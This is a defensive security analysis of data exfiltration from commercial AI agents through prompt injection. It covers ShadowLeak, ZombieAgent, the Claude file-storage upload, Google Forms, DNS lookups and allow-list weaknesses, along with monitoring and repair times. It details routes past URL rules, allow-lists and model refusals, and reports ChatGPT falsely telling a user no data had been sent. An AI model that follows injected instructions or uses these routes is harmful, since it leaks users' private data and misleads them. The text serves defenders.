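Short secrets are harder to protect by monitoring traffic, especially if the software inspects each request separately. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) asked an agent running on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to summarize web pages containing hidden instructions to send a secret to an outside server. The agent contacted that server in 88% of 480 runs, and in none of 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its reply to the user looked harmless.

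In half of the attack runs, the instructions told the agent to split the secret into four parts and send each in a separate request. Splitting lowered the share of runs in which the first request visibly contained sensitive data from 97% to 26%. The exact size of that drop is doubtful because the share reported for the first three requests together is even lower, which is impossible under the paper's definition. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. With direct links, the share of runs in which anything reached the attacker's server fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where in the page the instructions were. A single request was enough to count, so the full secret may have arrived even less often.

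Lan and colleagues also tested two filters on outgoing addresses, one that looks for words like "password" and one that looks for long random-looking strings. No secret got past either filter, but these tests used only attacks that sent everything at once. The second filter ignores any value of ten characters or fewer, so it cannot catch a four-character fragment.

Whether splitting a key helps the attacker depends on how much harder a fragment is to recognize. Suppose a filter catches 90% of requests that carry a whole key. An attacker who sends four fragments has to get all four past it, so splitting helps only if the filter catches fewer than 44% of requests that carry a fragment. A filter that looks for complete keys probably catches almost no fragments. One that adds up everything a session has sent to a given destination, as Lan and colleagues recommend, would treat the four requests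 much like a single large one. The attacker could then spread the fragments over several sessions or destinations, and the defender would have to add up requests across those too.

### Permitted destinations

An allow-list of destinations blocked every attempt in the same tests, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's address that no sensible list would include. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can send data through a legitimate site they have compromised or a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could then pass data to an attacker. An email from an assistant to its owner would raise very little suspicion.

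An allow-list can make attacks easier or harder to detect. An attempt to reach an unlisted address stands out, at least when the agent has a narrow job and no reason to go there. But attackers who know the list will use a permitted address, and the defender may have stopped checking that traffic because it is permitted. Logging the size and frequency of permitted requests would help if ordinary use is regular enough for data theft to change the pattern.

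### Who has to be watching

An alarm is useful only if legitimate activity seldom sets it off. Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is an attack, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff then receive about 100 false alarms for each real one, and will probably start dismissing them. A tight limit can reduce false alarms by making legitimate behavior more uniform. An accounting agent that may contact only three addresses has few legitimate reasons to try a fourth, whereas a research agent visits new sites all day. The signal must also be hard for attackers to avoid. They could evade the detector for fine-tuned weights just by training for longer.

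Someone other than the victim is often best placed to notice an attack. Users of a hijacked assistant see a normal reply, so the company that runs the agent has to monitor its outgoing requests. When attackers repeatedly try to get past a chatbot's classifiers, the provider can see the attempts and connect flags from different accounts, but a business that builds on the provider's model can't see them. To detect the theft of model weights, defenders need to monitor from equipment the intruder hasn't reached.

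The response also has to be faster than the leak. A security team that reviews alarms the next morning is quick enough to stop a theft that takes 200 days. A key sent in four requests leaks within seconds, so the software has to suspend the session automatically and a person can decide later whether the alarm was real.

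## Case reports from deployed products

Security researchers have repeatedly got private data out of commercial AI assistants that already restricted where data could go. Their reports are the best evidence of which route people take after a vendor closes the obvious one, and how much work it requires. A well-documented case proves that another route existed in that product, but even a long list of cases doesn't show how often attempts succeed, because researchers rarely write up a limit they failed to get past. The same ten published cases could appear whether one attempt in ten succeeds or nearly all do. Most of these researchers are also specialists, and they were demonstrating attacks, not stealing from customers.

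### ChatGPT's rules on links

An assistant can leak data just by opening a web address. The site's owner sees the whole address, which can include a name or the text of an email. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported this to OpenAI in early 2023. According to the blog's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI responded that December by checking whether an address was safe before ChatGPT loaded an image from it. OpenAI at first left the check out of some of its apps, and Rehberger later found ways past it.

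Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, reads web pages and, with permission, the user's email. *ShadowLeak*, a 2025 report by the security company Radware, describes an email with hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a web address containing them. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask for research on the day's mail. Images could load only from a limited set of trusted sites, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent opened itself. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not see them on its own network.

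The researchers found this route only after several failed attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data, and it refused again when they disguised the instruction as the user's own request. When given a suspicious address, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which helped them see why each attempt had failed. A few requests went through when the instructions named the browsing tool. More went through when the instructions told the agent to keep retrying, but some arrived without the data. The attack became reliable only when the researchers had the agent encode the data first, so that later checks received a meaningless string. It then worked every time in repeated tests.

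Nearly all of this is development cost, the F in the cost formula. Attacking each further victim would have taken one more email. If the researchers practiced on their own accounts, as seems likely, no victim could have noticed the failed attempts.

Radware reported the problem on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT would now open a web address only exactly as someone had supplied it, and would refuse to add anything to it, even when told to. An attacker could no longer have the agent put a stolen name into the address.

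On September 26, Radware reported a way around the restriction. In the attack, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the malicious email contains an address for every letter and digit, and the agent spells out the data by opening the matching addresses one after another. This complies with the rule because the agent doesn't alter any address. To keep the characters in order, Radware supplied a separate set of 36 addresses for each position, or 720 for a 20-character string. Three days later, the researchers submitted an improved version with a 100% success rate.

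A short script can write out 720 addresses, so the restriction added little to the attacker's work. But it made the attack easier to notice, because stealing 20 characters now took 20 requests to the same unfamiliar site instead of one. A monitor that looked for such bursts could have made the restriction much more effective.

OpenAI had also tried to stop attackers from leaving instructions in ChatGPT's memory. A chat could not use memory after it had used a connector, which links ChatGPT to a service such as Gmail. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. Radware got around both rules with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT. The file planted an instruction in memory to read a certain email before answering anything, and that email contained the addresses. ChatGPT read its memory before it used the connector, which the rules allowed. Sharing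 the file once was enough to make every later conversation leak.

The attack could also spread by itself. In another version, the agent sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically mailed the same malicious text to each of them. The development effort per victim then falls with every new inbox, and the attacker doesn't have to look for targets.

#### The repair after ZombieAgent

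OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after the report. Radware doesn't explain what changed. In January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter rule that would have stopped ZombieAgent as published. An agent may automatically open an address only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. Addresses an attacker has just made up would fail this test. This rule may not have been the December fix, since Rehberger dates the new checks to around August 2025.

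OpenAI says it decided against a simple list of reputable websites because some of them forward visitors to other sites, a weakness that Lan and colleagues also warned about. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company now applies its check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the product that ShadowLeak attacked.

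The rule still leaves a narrow way to leak data. An attacker whose website already has 36 pages in the index can assign a letter or digit to each page, then have the agent spell out the data by visiting the pages in order. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. With 1,296 indexed pages, each could stand for a pair of characters, which would halve the number of visits. Rehberger had not recently tested whether the trick still worked.

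Rehberger suggests refusing to open the same page twice in one session. The attacker would then need a separate set of pages for each position, as in ZombieAgent, but this time a crawler would have to find them all beforehand. Getting 720 pages indexed takes planning and time, and it leaves a public record. The obstacle is smaller for someone who already runs a large website. Rehberger considers the problem unsolved but thinks attacks have become more complex, which seems right.

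### Claude's web tool

Anthropic began with a stricter rule than OpenAI had. When it released its web-fetching tool to developers in September 2025, the tool already had the ban on composed addresses described earlier. It accepted addresses supplied by the user, returned by a web search or found on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic warned in its documentation that some risk remained. The same month, Willison tried to leak data through composed addresses in the consumer app and could not.

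Ayush Paul's leak relied on links in fetched pages. As Willison (2026) described in July, Paul's website asked visiting AI assistants to identify their user by browsing to the user's profile one letter at a time, and each page offered links for the next letter. Claude's requests spelled out the answer in the website's records. The personal details came from Claude's memories of earlier chats.

The attacker used the tool's own restrictions as part of the cover story, giving them as the reason for such a slow procedure. The site showed the malicious text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address in a browser would have seen nothing wrong.

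Anthropic removed the permission to follow such links but paid no bounty, saying its staff had already found the problem. Claude can now open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, which presumably makes it worse at tasks like working through a manual page by page. An attacker might still try to get a set of lettered pages into the search results, but the search would have to return the right page for each letter. That looks considerably harder than building a website, though it would take a test to confirm this.

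Radware and Paul both used an idea that Rehberger had published in 2023. An attacker who had read his blog only had to find a product where the idea still worked. The leak involving Claude's tool was published ten months after the tool's release. This may mean that the limit was fairly hard to get past, or that few people had tried.

### Permitted sites that store data for strangers

Other products let the agent write its own URLs but allow it to contact only certain sites. Such an allow-list fails if a permitted site lets an outsider collect the data the agent sends there.

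Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default could reach only a short list of sites, mostly for downloading software packages. Anthropic's own programming interface was on the list. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported in October 2025 that this interface includes a file-storage service, which stores each uploaded file in the account whose key is sent with it. A malicious document could supply the attacker's key, and Claude would upload the user's data to the attacker's account. One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, which would take about 30 million requests to send as text one character at a time.

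The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it, but Claude then refused for a long while, apparently because the visible key looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by mixing in a lot of harmless code. In this case, Rehberger needed some effort to get past the model's training but almost none to get past the allow-list after thinking of the storage service.

Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The site would stay on the list, but an upload with anyone else's key would fail.

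In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work with the files on a user's computer. Two days later PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route worked against Cowork. In the main demonstration, an attack on Claude Haiku, a small model, stole a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers. In a separate test, the much more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account. The attack never required the user's approval. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine.

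Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that used the storage service to steal conversations from an ordinary Claude session with no outside tools connected. The instructions arrived through a link that looked like a normal search result for Claude. The attack also relied on a page on claude.com that forwarded visitors to other sites. OpenAI gives this same weakness as a reason not to trust whole domains.

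#### Google Forms, twice

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, used a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load material from. The policy allowed Google's domain for documents, which also hosts Google's online forms. Loading a specially written address on that domain can fill in and submit a form. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how a malicious email got the assistant to display an image with such an address, which contained text from the user's emails. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted that text to the attacker. A single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

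The attacker did not need the form, because Superhuman's assistant could also search the web, and that feature would open any address, including one with the stolen text attached. As with ShadowLeak, the company had restricted images but left another way to send data out. An analyst using an attack tree would have added the web search as another branch and seen that the list of image sites did not, by itself, put an upper limit on anything.

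PromptArmor published the Superhuman case on January 12, 2026. On April 21 it told OpenAI that an attacker could use a form to steal email through Codex, OpenAI's agent, which had just gained features for everyday work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI has since fixed this. The check that OpenAI described in January should have caught the attack, because a web address containing someone's private email could not already have been in a public index. OpenAI had probably not applied the check to images in Codex. Rehberger had warned that developers elsewhere in the company might not know about the check.

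#### A logging service on the default list

Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its model from reading a password file and restricted its browser to an allow-list of sites. As described earlier, the model got around the block by using the command line. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* found that the default allow-list included a service, of a kind programmers use to test software, where anyone can create an address and read a log of the requests sent to it. An attacker could use it to receive the stolen passwords without setting up a server.

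A user watching the agent could have stopped it, but Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the model decide when to ask for review. PromptArmor did not report the problem privately, because Google had already warned users about this kind of risk. Willison notes that Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix.

Each of these sites was on its list for a sensible reason, and none of the companies running them did anything wrong. Google Forms, for example, delivered a submission to the form's owner, as it was designed to. A developer reviewing an allow-list therefore has to consider what a stranger with an account could do on each site, much more than whether the site's owner is trustworthy.

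### Entries that go out of date

An allowlist entry can also become dangerous after a developer adds it. Salesforce restricted which sites its Agentforce assistant could load images from, but one of the permitted domains had expired. Willison describes how Sasi Levi and colleagues at Noma Security registered that domain, then submitted malicious text through a form that businesses use to collect inquiries from potential customers. When an employee asked the assistant about the inquiry, it displayed an image from the researchers' domain, and the request for that image contained customers' email addresses.

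Besides injecting text, the researchers only had to register a lapsed domain that was still on the allow-list. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a second mechanism that prevents the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. Correcting the list alone would have stopped this attack, but another lapsed domain could have allowed the same attack again. A developer can reduce that risk by regularly checking who owns each permitted domain, which requires no changes to the model.

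### Programs that pass the data on

A limit on the agent may not cover the programs that handle its output. In the Copilot Cowork leak described earlier, the agent emailed only its own user, but when the user opened the message, an image in it triggered a request to the attacker's site.

Willison explains that the request could include a OneDrive link that lets anyone download a file without logging in, so a short link could leak a document of any size. This seriously weakens any defense that only limits how much data can leave, because the attacker downloads the file later from Microsoft's storage over a separate connection. Requiring a login for every download would have made the leaked link useless to an outsider.

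OpenAI blocked direct internet connections from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, but programs inside could still look up domain names. Answering a lookup may require passing the name to a server run by the domain's owner. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution Runtime* (2026), Check Point Research sent data out by putting small pieces of it in the names. Replies came back the same way, so the researchers could also run commands inside the environment.

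In one demonstration, a customized version of ChatGPT acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the data anywhere. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if its environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed approval. OpenAI had found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on February 20, 2026.

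The lookups were a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Unlike in the Google Forms cases, nobody had decided to permit the destination. The environment made lookups as part of its normal operation, and a developer reviewing the list of allowed websites would not have found them.

### How much extra work the attackers did

The table compares the cases. The extra effort is what the attacker needed in addition to text that the model would follow.

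| Product | Limit in force | Route used instead | Extra effort | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Images only from trusted sites | The agent's browsing tool | Several rounds of failed attempts, then one email per victim | ChatGPT may not alter addresses |
| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | No altered addresses | A ready-made address for each character | A generated list and one request per character | Fixed in December 2025 |
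| Claude's web tool | No composed addresses | Links on pages already fetched | A purpose-built website and one request per letter | Claude may not follow those links |
| Claude's sandbox and Cowork | Allow-list of sites | Anthropic's file storage | An Anthropic account and some rewording | Updates to Cowork's virtual machine |
| Superhuman | Allow-list for images | A Google form | Creating a form | Vulnerable features disabled, then patched |
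| Codex | No approval needed for images | A Google form | Creating a form, with a published method to copy | Fixed by May 2026 |
| Antigravity | Allow-list for the browser | A request-logging service | Creating a logging address | On Google's list of known issues |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Allow-list for images | An expired domain still on the list | Registering the domain | List corrected and a check on links added |
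| Copilot Cowork | Mail without approval only to the user | Images in that mail | Waiting for the user to open it | – |
| ChatGPT's code environment | No direct internet access | Domain-name lookups | A domain with its own server, and data split into pieces | Fixed in February 2026 |

Nothing in the fourth column would deter a motivated attacker. Most of it is free or nearly free, and the rest is the time an expert needs to find the route. Only the ShadowLeak report describes that work in any detail. The other reports mostly present the finished attack, which makes rerouting look easier than it may have been. Even so, only the first person to find a route has to do that work, as the second Google Forms case illustrates.

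The limits differed in how much data an attacker could take. A ban on composed addresses left routes that carried one character per request, so stealing a 5,000-character email would have taken about 5,000 requests. An allow-list with a bad entry let the attacker take whole emails or files at once. This difference matters little for a name or a password, but it could make stealing a folder of contracts impractical. If a product has to let its agent browse freely, restricting how the agent forms addresses may protect large files better than a carelessly compiled list of sites.

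#### Repair times

Repairs took from days to months. PromptArmor reported the Superhuman vulnerability on a Friday night, and by Monday the company had disabled the affected features. It deployed a first patch the next day and more about ten days later. PromptArmor reported further problems in January. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent.

These delays matter because a limit doesn't stop attackers who know a way around it. The ZombieAgent fix on December 16 came 181 days after the ShadowLeak report on June 18. Radware had a working way to steal data from ChatGPT for about 130 of those days, counting only from the dates of its reports. A criminal who found the same two routes might have had longer, since OpenAI would have had no report to act on. To keep attacks difficult for long, a vendor has to close routes faster than people find new ones. It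 can gain time by disabling a feature until a proper repair is ready, as Superhuman did.

### Attacks that stopped working

The same reports also contain evidence that limits worked, though their headlines are about failures. After OpenAI banned altered addresses, Radware found that ChatGPT refused to add data to a link even when told to. The researchers had to replace a method that had leaked whole records with one that leaked single characters. Claude had an equivalent rule, and Paul never got it to open an address it had composed. Both attacks still succeeded by using something the rule permitted.

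Anthropic left Claude's file-storage route open for some time after the first report. In January, nearly 12 weeks later, PromptArmor could use essentially the same, already published method on a new product. Radware, by contrast, had to develop a new attack for ChatGPT. These are only two cases, and the products differed in many ways, but this is what one would expect if closing a channel forces attackers to repeat their development work.

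Fixing one product does not protect a company's other products. Rehberger had also reported the image leak in 2023 to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness. Microsoft generally prevented Bing Chat from loading images that May, according to Embrace The Red. Three years later, images leaked data from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Superhuman's other products had a similar problem. Its new agent, Superhuman Go, displayed images from any site, so PromptArmor did not need Google Forms there. Companies that add AI features quickly may have to apply the same limit many times, and an attacker can use any product they miss.

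Developers can also limit what the agent can access, which helps however the attacker tries to get data out. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it. Keeping credentials out would have protected the passwords in Antigravity from theft through either the command line or the logging service. When a coding agent needs some credentials, Willison recommends using ones for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could still steal them but would gain much less.
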